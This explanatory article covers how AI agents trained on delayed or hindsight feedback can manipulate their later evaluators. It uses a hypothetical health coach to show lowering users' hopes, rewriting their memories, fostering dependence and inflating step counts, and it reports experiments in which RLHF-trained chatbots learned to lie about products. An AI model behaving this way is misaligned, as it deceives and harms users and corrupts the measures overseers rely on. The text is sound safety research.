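# How AI agents can influence the later evaluator or the outcome measure when feedback is delayed

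## What is delayed feedback, and what can an agent change before it arrives?

Delayed feedback is a judgement or measurement that people collect after the consequences of an AI system's action have had time to appear. A school might score tutoring software by its pupils' exam results at the end of term, or a shop might ask a customer a month later whether the laptop was worth the money. People more often ask at once whether an answer looked good. That is quick and cheap, but it rewards any answer that sounds good, including one that makes false promises. Waiting lets people discover false promises, but it also gives the system time to affect the evaluation. If the system keeps dealing with the person who will later judge it, or can access the records behind the score, it can raise the score by influencing the judge or changing the records, without improving what people wanted.

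### Agents, rewards and evaluators

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program, the *agent*, improves by trial and error. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and the *reward* is the number that training tries to increase. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first, the policy switches the heater more or less at random. The thermostat doesn't need to understand comfort or want a reward in order to improve. Over many rounds, training makes the choices that led to reward more frequent, until the heater comes on when the room is cold.

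The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards count in training. With a horizon of T steps, training tries to increase the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r₍T₋₁₎

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards weigh. At a horizon of one, only r₀ remains. Training of that kind could never teach a thermostat to warm the house ahead of a cold night, because the benefit arrives several steps after the action.

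Nobody can write a formula for good advice as they can for room temperature, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements instead. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between alternative answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The *evaluator* is whoever supplies the judgement that becomes the reward. This can be a hired annotator, another AI model or, often, the user.

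Lambert points out that in standard RLHF an episode is one prompt and one answer, so the horizon is a single step, although developers can treat a longer conversation as several steps. Laboratories now combine RLHF with other methods, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can disempower their users, describes human feedback as still central and notes that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) also argues that the field as a whole relies heavily on real-time judgements of single responses, which miss effects that arrive late or build up slowly.

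### From action to reward

Delayed feedback has four stages: the agent acts, the consequences unfold, somebody measures them or asks the evaluator about them, and the training system turns the result into a reward. With immediate feedback, the evaluator rates the action before its consequences unfold, so they have to guess what those will be.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who needs a product with 8K resolution. A chatbot falsely says that one of the options has it, and the customer rates the conversation highly. This rating is *foresight feedback*, which is based on the evaluator's prediction of the consequences, and here the chatbot's own words shaped that prediction. *Hindsight feedback* is given after the evaluator has seen the consequences, in this case a product without 8K. Liang and colleagues simulated those consequences instead of waiting for them,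 and this made the chatbot more truthful in their experiments.

Their model divides time into an interaction phase, in which the user talks with the AI, and an acting phase, in which the conversation is over and the user makes decisions and lives with them. An assistant that sends messages every day doesn't fit this division, because it keeps influencing the user while the consequences unfold, up to the day of the survey.

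Existing health coaches get feedback after short delays. HeartSteps, a clinical trial of an activity app for people with high blood pressure, used a learning algorithm to time its suggestions. *Did we personalize?* (2023) reports that there were five decision times a day and that the reward was the logarithm of the user's step count in the 30 minutes after each. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) deployed a web-based language-model coach that read data from Apple's Health app and could send email. Users rated its responses from one to five stars. The pilot had seven users, and the researchers did not train the language model itself, so it is an example of immediate rating in a real product but provides little evidence about the effects of training on such ratings.

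### A coach with a 90-day score

An imaginary coach of the same sort waits much longer for feedback. A company gives each user a language-model agent for 90 days. The agent sends daily messages, reads the step counter, and can use the user's calendar, email and shopping accounts. On day 90 the user answers a survey question, "How satisfied are you with your progress?", on a scale from 0 to 10. The company adds this score to the average number of steps recorded per day over the last week, in thousands. The sum is the reward, and the company uses the rewards from many users to adjust the policy.

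The company wants better health for its users. The survey answer and the step count are *outcome indicators*, recorded quantities that stand in for health. There are several indicators to choose from. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a review of statistical problems in the field, mentions later step counts, users' feelings about physical activity and their engagement with the app as possible rewards for HeartSteps. Engagement would be a poor choice for the 90-day coach, because a user who cannot manage without the app also scores well on it.

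The coach is meant to raise both indicators by improving the user's health. It finds walks that fit the user's day, so the user walks more and gets fitter. An *influence channel* is a causal route by which the agent can change its later score without achieving the intended outcome, and the coach has four of them.

First, the agent can change the user's preferences. Suppose the user started at 4,000 steps a day and hoped to reach 8,000. Every week the coach writes that 4,000 is plenty at this age and that ambitious targets only bring stress. By day 90 the user has lowered their goal, met it, and sincerely reports being satisfied. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Training the assistant for her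 future satisfaction favours soothing her worries about health over continuing to encourage her, and Alice ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

Not every such change is a fault. If the user has a bad knee, a lower target may be sound advice. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) worry in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a system trained on human feedback could make people's preferences easier to satisfy, but they add that nobody should want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

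An agent can also change the user's memories and beliefs. On day 85 the coach sends a cheerful review of "your journey so far", which dwells on three good weeks, leaves out the other nine, and gives the starting point as 2,500 steps instead of 4,000. The user still wants to reach 8,000 as much as ever but now believes they have been making progress. Carroll and colleagues combine preferences, beliefs and emotions into one "cognitive state", meaning anything in the person that affects the evaluation. This is convenient for their mathematics, but a designer benefits from keeping them separate, because showing the user the raw step log before the survey would correct the false memory but not restore the lowered hopes.

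The coach can also change the user's circumstances instead of how the user thinks. It takes over meal plans, grocery orders and medical appointments, and schedules these tasks for the evening when the user used to meet a walking group. After three months, the group has stopped calling and the user no longer knows how to do any of the tasks. If a low score might mean losing the coach, it is now prudent for the user to answer generously, even if they remember the 90 days accurately.

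Agents with this kind of reach are already on sale. OpenAI's Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT, came to the $20-a-month plan in December 2026 and can send emails and make purchases in the accounts that a user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises that they take on ongoing responsibilities and find ways to help before the user asks. In one example, the assistant requests a price-match refund on a television once the user approves. The same access reaches appointments, subscriptions and records, so an assistant's effects no longer depend on changing the user's opinions, though none of this is evidence that Dots manipulate anyone.

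The last channel is the indicator itself. The user's phone and watch both count steps. The coach changes a setting so that the health record adds the two counts, and a 4,000-step day appears as 8,000. This is *measurement tampering*, which means changing measurements so that they show a good outcome that did not occur. The coach does not need to persuade the user of anything, or even get the user to look at the record.

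Some made-up numbers show how little of this the reward can register.

| What the coach did | Steps walked per day | Steps recorded per day | Survey answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3 | 7 |
| Improved the user's health | 7,000 | 7,000 | 8 | 15 |
| Lowered the user's hopes | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8 | 12 |
| Retold the 90 days | 4,000 | 4,000 | 7 | 11 |
| Made the user dependent | 4,000 | 4,000 | 6 | 10 |
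| Inflated the step count | 4,000 | 8,000 | 3 | 11 |
| Lowered hopes and inflated the count | 4,000 | 8,000 | 8 | 16 |

The company's database contains only the last three columns. In this example, no single channel beats honest coaching, but two together do. Different numbers would give a different ranking. The channels can also strengthen one another, since a user who sees 8,000 on the screen will probably also be happier with the coach.

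### What the wait adds

Some of these changes don't require delayed feedback. An annotator who rates a single answer on the spot can be swayed by flattery, an air of authority or the omission of awkward facts, and Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF can reward all three. They also cite clickbait, where a misleading headline gets clicks immediately and so is rewarded even at a horizon of one. Immediate feedback can therefore reward an agent for creating false beliefs and, in a weak form, for shifting preferences, since one persuasive message can change what a reader wants for the next minute or two. Tampering with the indicator depends more on access than on time. An agent with permission to edit the table of star ratings could change a rating within a second of receiving it.

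Dependence takes longer to create, because habits have to form and alternatives have to fall away. The coach can retell the 90 days only after they have happened. Lowering a hope that someone has held for years probably takes many messages too. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that if a form of influence takes at least N steps, an agent with a horizon shorter than N cannot carry it out during training.

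Delay and horizon are easy to confuse. Suppose the coach sent one message on day 1 and then nothing until the survey. The delay would still be 90 days, but the agent would have only one step, so any influence would have to fit into that message. The slow channels of influence become available when the agent keeps acting during the wait and training credits the final score to the whole sequence of actions.

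Delaying feedback also removes some ways to influence it. An agent can get a good rating in January by promising the user that they will be running 10 kilometres by spring, but the promise will hurt its rating in April if the user still can't. Clickbait also loses its appeal over time, and Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons in its recommendations. Moving from an immediate rating to a 90-day score therefore removes some kinds of influence and introduces others, and the balance depends largely on what the agent can change in the meantime.

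### Possible, rewarded and learned

The coach may be able to double the step count, but doing so wouldn't necessarily increase its reward, and even if it would, a trained coach might not do it. Discussions of the subject often assume that an agent has an incentive to do whatever it can do, or that it does whatever it has an incentive to do.

An influence is possible if some action open to the agent would produce it. If the coach can only read the health record, it cannot change how the record counts steps. An influence is rewarded if it would also raise the score. If the coach can change the record but the company takes its step count from a sealed pedometer, the coach can inflate the recorded count, but doing so won't raise its score. An influence is learned if training produces a policy that exerts it. Even if the company scores the editable record, the coach might not learn to inflate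 the count, either because no version of the agent tried changing the setting during training, or because the company updated the policy on same-day ratings and used the 90-day score only for its annual report.

Krueger and colleagues define terms for the second and third of these. An incentive is *present* to the extent that a behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *pursued* by a learner that actually behaves that way. For example, if a system predicts what users will click on, and some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, an incentive to drive away the harder ones is present. An algorithm that gets no information about how its choices alter the audience will not learn to do this. An algorithm with that information might also fail to learn it, because it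 is hard to work out which recommendations drive people away, or because another way of improving the score is easier.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Much of what the coach could do can be learned from a list of its permissions. Finding out whether an influence is rewarded takes analysis or an experiment, because it depends on the scoring rule and on how people respond. Finding out what a system has learned requires observing its behaviour after training. Even then, the cause may be unclear, because influence also occurs without being rewarded. For example, a person could become dependent on the coach after it had done their errands for three months, even if the company had never scored it.

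## Does judging outcomes in hindsight stop an AI from misleading its users?

The 90-day coach shows how a delayed score can go wrong. An immediate score also has a fault, but there is good experimental evidence that judging outcomes in hindsight corrects it. Most of that evidence comes from Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the method Liang and colleagues used to train their more truthful shopping chatbot.

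Others have since argued for considering longer-term effects. Denton and colleagues call relying on quick ratings "alignment myopia" and worry that over time it could harm people's thinking, relationships, emotional well-being and sense of agency. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve their users' well-being, proposes rewarding later results such as reduced regret and steady progress towards a goal. It cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily took personal advice from AI assistants but were no better off for it.

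### Why forecasts reward false optimism

A customer who rates the shopping chatbot immediately must predict how the purchase will turn out, mostly from what the chatbot said. Training on these ratings then favours answers that raise the customer's expectations. The chatbot can raise them truthfully if the shop has a suitable television, but otherwise only a false or misleading answer will work.

Liang and colleagues express this in a few formulas. Let k be the moment when the conversation ends and N the number of steps that follow. At each step t the world is in some state sₜ, the user takes an action aₜ, and r measures how much good this does a person with preferences θ. The *hindsight value* of a course of events is the sum of these benefits, with later ones discounted by γ:

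U = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), for t from k to k + N

Nobody knows the course of events in advance, so the evaluator needs an average over the possibilities. Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and let EU(s, z) be the expected value of U if the world is in state s and the user acts as somebody in that state of mind would. Then

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

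expected hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b stands for the user's beliefs, and P stands for the predictions of a *world model*, a program that predicts consequences from its own information w. The user's state of mind z appears in both formulas because it affects what the user will do. For example, a false claim may well persuade them to buy. But z affects how good the purchase looks only in the foresight value.

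Suppose a shop has no 8K television. A customer who needs one gains 1 by buying a suitable set, loses 1 by buying an unsuitable one, and stays at 0 by leaving. If the chatbot falsely says a set has 8K and the customer becomes 90% sure of it, the foresight value of buying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer leaves with 0, so foresight feedback rewards the lie. With a world model that has the specifications, the same purchase scores −1, so hindsight feedback rewards the truth.

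This works only if the chatbot's words don't affect the world model's beliefs. When the world model is itself a language model, designers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model is then safe from manipulation, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot can still benefit from errors it didn't cause, however. If the world model overrates cheap televisions, training will favour steering customers towards them.

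### Training a shop assistant on simulated outcomes

The version published in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics covers advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping scenarios, a customer sees three products of one type, such as televisions or dishwashers, but cannot see the eight features of each. The customer must have one particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot about it. The chatbot usually has the answer, but in some scenarios the product description omits that feature. The restaurant and course scenarios have the same structure, with features such as the freshness of the fish or the instructor's background.

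Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two competing shops, decided at each shop whether to buy one of the three products, and then judged which shop's service was more satisfactory. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each chatbot.

They varied what the simulated customer knew when it compared the shops. With immediate feedback, it knew only the conversations and its own decisions. With *partial hindsight*, it also received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the product it had bought met the requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, it received all the information.

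The researchers used two common training methods. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains the chatbot against a reward model, as in standard RLHF. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and trains the chatbot directly on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers.

To check the results, the researchers calculated a "true utility" that training did not use. It was 1 if the customer bought a product with the required feature, −1 if they bought one without it, and 0 if they bought nothing. If the customer also cared about price, a suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The figures below are for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings converted to the same −1 to 1 scale.

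| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have been better off buying nothing. A company that looked only at satisfaction would have picked the most harmful of the six chatbots. Partial hindsight brought most of the improvement, and oracle hindsight added only 0.05 or 0.06.

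*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) concluded that training on immediate feedback had made the chatbots less committed to reporting the truth, more than it had confused them about it. The researchers tested the same chatbots on cases where they controlled what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product. When Llama-3-8B had information that the product lacked the required feature, it claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When it had no information either way, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the products and estimated what they believed from the probability of each answer.

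Models trained with hindsight were also more truthful outside the shopping task than those trained on immediate feedback. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up statements, Llama-3-8B was right 57% of the time before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training with partial hindsight. Partial hindsight improved only slightly on the original model, but it avoided the drop seen with immediate feedback.

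### Two hundred shoppers

Simulated customers might not react like people, so Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online in the United States for a study. They drew ten shopping scenarios at random and assigned 20 people to each. Half of the participants interacted with a version of Llama-3-8B trained by DPO on immediate feedback, which the researchers call RLHF, and half with a version trained on partial hindsight.

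Each participant received a requirement, such as "must have 8K resolution", and could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate how often people regretted their decisions.

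| Chatbot | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| RLHS | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

When people made their decisions, they were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots. Once they learned the facts, satisfaction with the RLHF chatbot fell by more than a point, while satisfaction with the RLHS chatbot barely changed. The RLHF chatbot gave false information in 80% of the ten scenarios and the RLHS chatbot in none. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the RLHS chatbot, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the RLHF chatbot, so a shop could not have used the RLHF chatbot's immediate ratings to tell good service from bad.

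The differences in hindsight rating, utility and regret are far too large to be due to chance, but they come from a narrow set of conversations. The researchers generated the chatbots' answers beforehand, and everyone in the same group read the same ones. The study is therefore better evidence of how other people would react to these answers than of how the chatbots would handle other requests.

The typical participant finished in about five minutes and learned the "outcome" from a line of text on the screen, without waiting for a delivery. The study shows that real people respond to simulated hindsight much as the simulated customers did. It did not test what happens when people live with a purchase for three months.

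### What the theory holds fixed

In the first version of the RLHS paper, from January 2025, Liang and colleagues state three assumptions behind their theory: the user's preferences are constant, people can accurately estimate all the benefits they have received so far, and the AI's output doesn't change how the world responds to the user's actions.

Each assumption rules out something that the 90-day coach could do. If preferences are constant, the coach cannot talk the user into a lower target. If people judge past benefits accurately, a flattering account of the 90 days won't help the coach. If only the user's actions change the world, the coach cannot take over the user's errands or make the health record count every step twice. The later version calculates the hindsight value from a world model, so the formula no longer depends on the user's memory. That version still holds θ fixed, and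 only the user acts after the conversation.

These assumptions suit a television purchase, because the conversation lasts a few minutes and the chatbot cannot change the number of pixels on the screen. The conclusions become unreliable when applied to an assistant that stays in contact with its user.

For example, the theory implies that longer hindsight is better. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluation stops after N steps, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

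γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest benefits possible in one step. If γ is 0.9 and benefits lie between −1 and 1, this limit is about 6.3 after ten steps and 0.09 after fifty. A further theorem extends the result to evaluators who make random mistakes, as long as they make fewer of them when the difference between two outcomes is larger.

This formula counts only one error, the value of the consequences after the cut-off. It leaves out any change in the evaluator during the wait, and an evaluator whom the agent has won over makes mistakes in one direction, not at random. Extending the coach's wait from ten days to fifty would reveal more of the effects on the user's health, which the proof accounts for, but it would also allow forty more days of messages about how ambitious targets bring stress, which the proof does not account for.

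No preference shift or tampering appeared in Liang and colleagues' experiments, but this is no evidence that hindsight prevents them, because the researchers fixed both the users' requirements and the product facts. In the human study, they told participants what they needed and calculated true utility from that requirement, whatever the chatbot said. Suppose a real customer wants an 8K television, but the chatbot argues that nobody can see the difference from a sofa. The customer buys a 4K television, likes it and gives a high rating a month later. That rating would be the same whether the advice was sound or a way to sell old stock. The study's scoring rule would count the purchase as −1, because the customer could not change the requirement. The chatbot could also lie about a product's features, but it could not change the record of which features the product had.

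In practice, RLHS also falls slightly short of the formula. The simulated customer who compared the two shops had read both conversations as well as the outcomes. With hindsight, the customer no longer had to guess whether the television had 8K, but a friendly chatbot could still earn some credit unrelated to the purchase by making the customer feel better about the service.

Liang and colleagues themselves found a further limit. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them and cost $950, option B had them and cost $770, and option C cost $584 but its description didn't mention them. The customer could not see the prices. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight replied that A was the only one that met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the customer saw nothing wrong with the purchase in hindsight. To discover the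 mistake, the customer would have needed to know that B also had adjustable racks and cost less.

Liang and colleagues explain that partial hindsight doesn't cover the products the customer passed over, so it can still encourage a chatbot to conceal or misstate prices. Customers will often discover a misleading half-truth about the product they chose once they own it, but they may never discover one about a product they rejected. This gap matters more because training on immediate feedback made such half-truths more harmful. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues estimate that an answer with a literally true but misleading statement lowered the customer's utility by 0.49 before that training and by 0.89 after it.

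### Waiting for outcomes or simulating them

In an early workshop abstract, Liang and colleagues credited the benefit to "simply delaying human feedback". Their later method replaces the delay with a simulation, because letting real people suffer the consequences of bad advice to train a chatbot raises practical and ethical difficulties. Simulation is also much faster. Their simulated customers produced a full set of comparisons in days, while the 90-day coach would need three months for a single round of feedback.

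A simulation can also provide information that waiting for the real outcome cannot. Real customers get partial hindsight at best, because they live with one dishwasher and never find out how the others would have worked. The researchers could provide oracle hindsight in the experiment because they had written the whole catalogue. The chatbot also cannot act inside the world model, so it cannot interfere with the outcome before somebody judges it.

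However, a simulation contains only the consequences that its world model can predict. In the simulated shop, the researchers decided in advance that one feature, sometimes together with the price, determined whether a purchase was good. A real buyer might find that the 8K television is too heavy for the wall, or that they hardly watch it. Feedback given after a real delay includes surprises like these, along with the reactions of real people.

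Some tasks need a more accurate simulation than others. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the small assistant's own model, true utility under PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 under immediate feedback. They also compared their simulated customer with people in ten shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority every time and took the same actions in 95% of cases. Liang and colleagues expect the method to improve as world models become more capable.

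Simulated users have done less well in other tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how often AI agents succeeded with simulated users and with people in the United States. The simulations underestimated the agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tried to reproduce people's known tendency to disclose more when they have explicit control over their information. Some of the simulated users did the opposite. They also tended to behave in idealised ways and to apply security rules too readily. Predicting which shop someone will choose when one stated feature decides the matter is probably about as easy as simulating a person gets. It is much harder to predict whether somebody will still be going for walks after three months of encouragement.

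A simulated version of the coach would also lose some of the protection the shop had. In the shop, the world model could look up whether a television had 8K without seeing the conversation. For the coach, the world model could still work out the user's fitness from the steps they walked, but a simulated user would first have to read 90 days of messages to determine the number of steps. The same simulated user would then answer the satisfaction survey. If the simulation omits how such messages change people's hopes, the company won't find out that the coach is lowering them. If the simulation is realistic enough to include this effect, the simulated user will reach day 90 with a lower target and give the coach a high score.

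## Why can changing the later judge pay better than serving the user?

A user who reaches day 90 with lower hopes will give the coach a high score, but lowering those hopes may not be the coach's best plan. Persuasion takes days that the coach could have spent finding better walks, and the user may resent it while it lasts. Whether persuasion is the better plan depends partly on how long the coach can collect the higher scores afterwards, and partly on which version of the user judges the days before the change.

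### A model in which the judge can change

The standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function that scores every step. Nothing the agent does can alter this function. Carroll and colleagues removed that restriction in what they call a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

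- S is the set of states of the world, such as the user's fitness and the weather.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the transition rule. It gives the probability that action aₜ takes the world from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ and the person from θₜ to θₜ₊₁.
- R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ. There is one such function for every θ in Θ.

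When the coach writes that 4,000 steps are plenty, the message hardly affects s but may change θ. A 4,000-step day can then be worth 3 to the user who hoped for 8,000 steps and 8 to the same user after giving up that goal. The model includes both ratings but doesn't specify which one counts. It also includes the user's ratings of days spent in a different frame of mind, such as the ambitious day-1 user's rating of day 90 and the contented day-90 user's rating of day 1.

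People's standards change without any AI, so influence has to mean a change relative to something. Carroll and colleagues compare every policy with an *inaction policy*, π_noop, under which the agent always does nothing. The person's *natural evolution* is the probability distribution over the sequence of cognitive states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on under that policy. A policy π influences the person if

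P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximises it, not just some of them, changes the natural evolution.

In another respect the definition is very broad, because it includes side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. The person's opinion doesn't affect the score, but if random actions happen to change the person, the objective still creates an influence incentive. Under earlier definitions, this would have counted as an accident. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they doubt that accidental influence is generally harmless.

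### Who judges the earlier days

To train an agent, a company has to combine the ratings of many steps into one number. Suppose there are H steps, numbered from 0 to H − 1, and θ_H is the person's cognitive state after the last of them. Two of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues study are

real-time reward = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), for t from 0 to H − 1

final reward = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H), for t from 0 to H − 1

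Under real-time reward, the person judges each step as they are at that step. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to this, because their reward is usually a click or some other sign of engagement at the moment of the recommendation. Under final reward, the person as they are at the end judges every step, including those from before they changed. (Other objectives use the preferences the person started with, or those they would have had without the agent.)

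Retrospective feedback resembles final reward because it comes only from the person as they are at the end of the interaction. Carroll and colleagues describe a chatbot whose users rate the whole conversation afterwards with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A reward model trained on these ratings learns how people see a conversation after it ends. Carroll and colleagues interpret the original 2017 form of RLHF similarly, since people compared short recordings of an agent's behaviour and their opinions could develop as they watched. The interpretation also extends to a single chatbot answer if each fragment of text counts as a step, because the annotator judges the beginning after reading the whole answer, though they admit that this stretches the idea of a preference change.

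These comparisons assume, among other simplifications, that the reward model can infer the evaluator's cognitive state from the information it has. If it can't, it learns an unstructured mixture of different people's views at different times, which Carroll and colleagues expect would also create incentives for influence. The target of influence also depends on who the evaluator is. If hired annotators judge recordings of other people's conversations, the agent gains by influencing the annotators, and any effect on the people in the recordings is indirect.

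The 90-day coach fits final reward more closely than most real systems do, because the person who answers the survey also received the coaching. The survey yields one answer instead of a sum of 90 daily ratings, but that answer covers the whole period and comes entirely from the user as they are on day 90. The step count, by contrast, doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

A good argument for final reward, as for hindsight feedback, is that people usually know more at the end. But this assumes that the person's standards changed because they learned something. The argument does not hold if the standards changed because the agent influenced the person.

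### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer at the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views. The original Bob never wants to see such material, even if he becomes a believer, while the converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he stops believing.

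| Who judges | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

The paper's main text gives the values for showing the material. The values for doing nothing come from an appendix example about a fitness app and a tired woman called Diana, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.

Under real-time reward, the original Bob judges the first act of influence and scores it −100. By the next step he is a believer, so he scores each further act 100. Over H steps, constant influence earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing earns 10H. Under final reward, the converted Bob also judges the first act and scores it 100, so constant influence earns 100H.

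| Number of steps | Do nothing, either objective | Always influence, real-time reward | Always influence, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

Real-time reward therefore favours leaving Bob alone over one or two steps and converting him over three or more. Final reward favours converting him even over one step. Carroll and colleagues call final reward a "carte blanche" for influence, because what the person thought at the start doesn't affect it.

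Under real-time reward, the original Bob's objections have some effect. If he rated the first exposure at −1,000 instead of −100, the system would need 13 steps instead of three to come out ahead. Under final reward, his objections have no effect, because Bob rates the exposure only after it has converted him. Over a single step, influence scores higher whenever the converted Bob's rating of the influence (100) is higher than the original Bob's rating of being left alone (10). The original Bob could rate the exposure at minus one million without changing the result.

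Carroll and colleagues argue that the problem remains even if Bob replaces −100 with a more negative rating that reflects how many steps he will spend as a believer, because the converted Bob could adjust his ratings too. They compare this to strategic voting. If the original Bob exaggerates his dislike until influencing him no longer increases total reward, the converted Bob can exaggerate his enthusiasm until it does, and the numbers grow without limit.

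Another defence is that real-time reward gives the right answer. On this view, Bob is better off as a believer who enjoys 100 points' worth of videos every day than as a sceptic who gets 10, and the system ought to convert him. This assumes that ratings from different times can be added up and that a point means the same to Bob whether he is a believer or a sceptic. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, and another example from the paper makes them harder to accept.

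| Who judges | Doing nothing | Influencing |
|---|---|---|
| Original person | 5 | 0 |
| Changed person | 25 | 20 |

Here the two versions of the person agree that the agent should do nothing. But the changed person rates everything higher, so the agent maximises real-time reward by influencing the person at every step except the last. Over three steps, this plan gets a total reward of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while doing nothing throughout gets 15.

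Applying final reward to the same numbers gives a different plan. The agent does nothing for two steps, as both versions of the person want, and changes the person on the last step. The changed person then looks back and awards 25 + 25 + 20 = 70. The agent would look blameless for most of its time with the user. A coach could do the equivalent by helping honestly for twelve weeks and then spending the last few days putting the user in a generous mood.

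### Why a long enough horizon favours influence

The advantage of influence in Bob's case doesn't depend on his particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for real-time reward, Theorem 1. It covers simple DR-MDPs with finitely many states and no randomness. The person has two possible cognitive states, θ_old and θ_new, and starts in θ_old. One action, taken in a state the agent can reach, permanently moves the person to θ_new.

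The theorem compares long-run averages. For a policy π that starts from world state s and cognitive state θ, let

r̄(π, s, θ) = limit of (real-time reward over the first h steps) / h, as h grows without bound

Let s₀ be the world state at the start and s′ the world state just after the change. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε greater than 0,

r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_old) > ε

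where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the person. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon H is large enough. In words, if the changed person would give better ratings per step than the original person would give for the best possible service, then over a long enough period every optimal policy changes the person.

The proof works because changing the person causes a fixed loss, while the benefit keeps growing. The agent needs k steps to reach the right state and change the person. Those steps may earn terrible ratings, but their effect on the average approaches zero as h grows. Because the world is finite and has no randomness, every fixed policy eventually settles into a repeating cycle, so the averages exist. The influencing policy's average is more than ε above that of every alternative, so after enough steps its total is ahead by more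 than ε × h.

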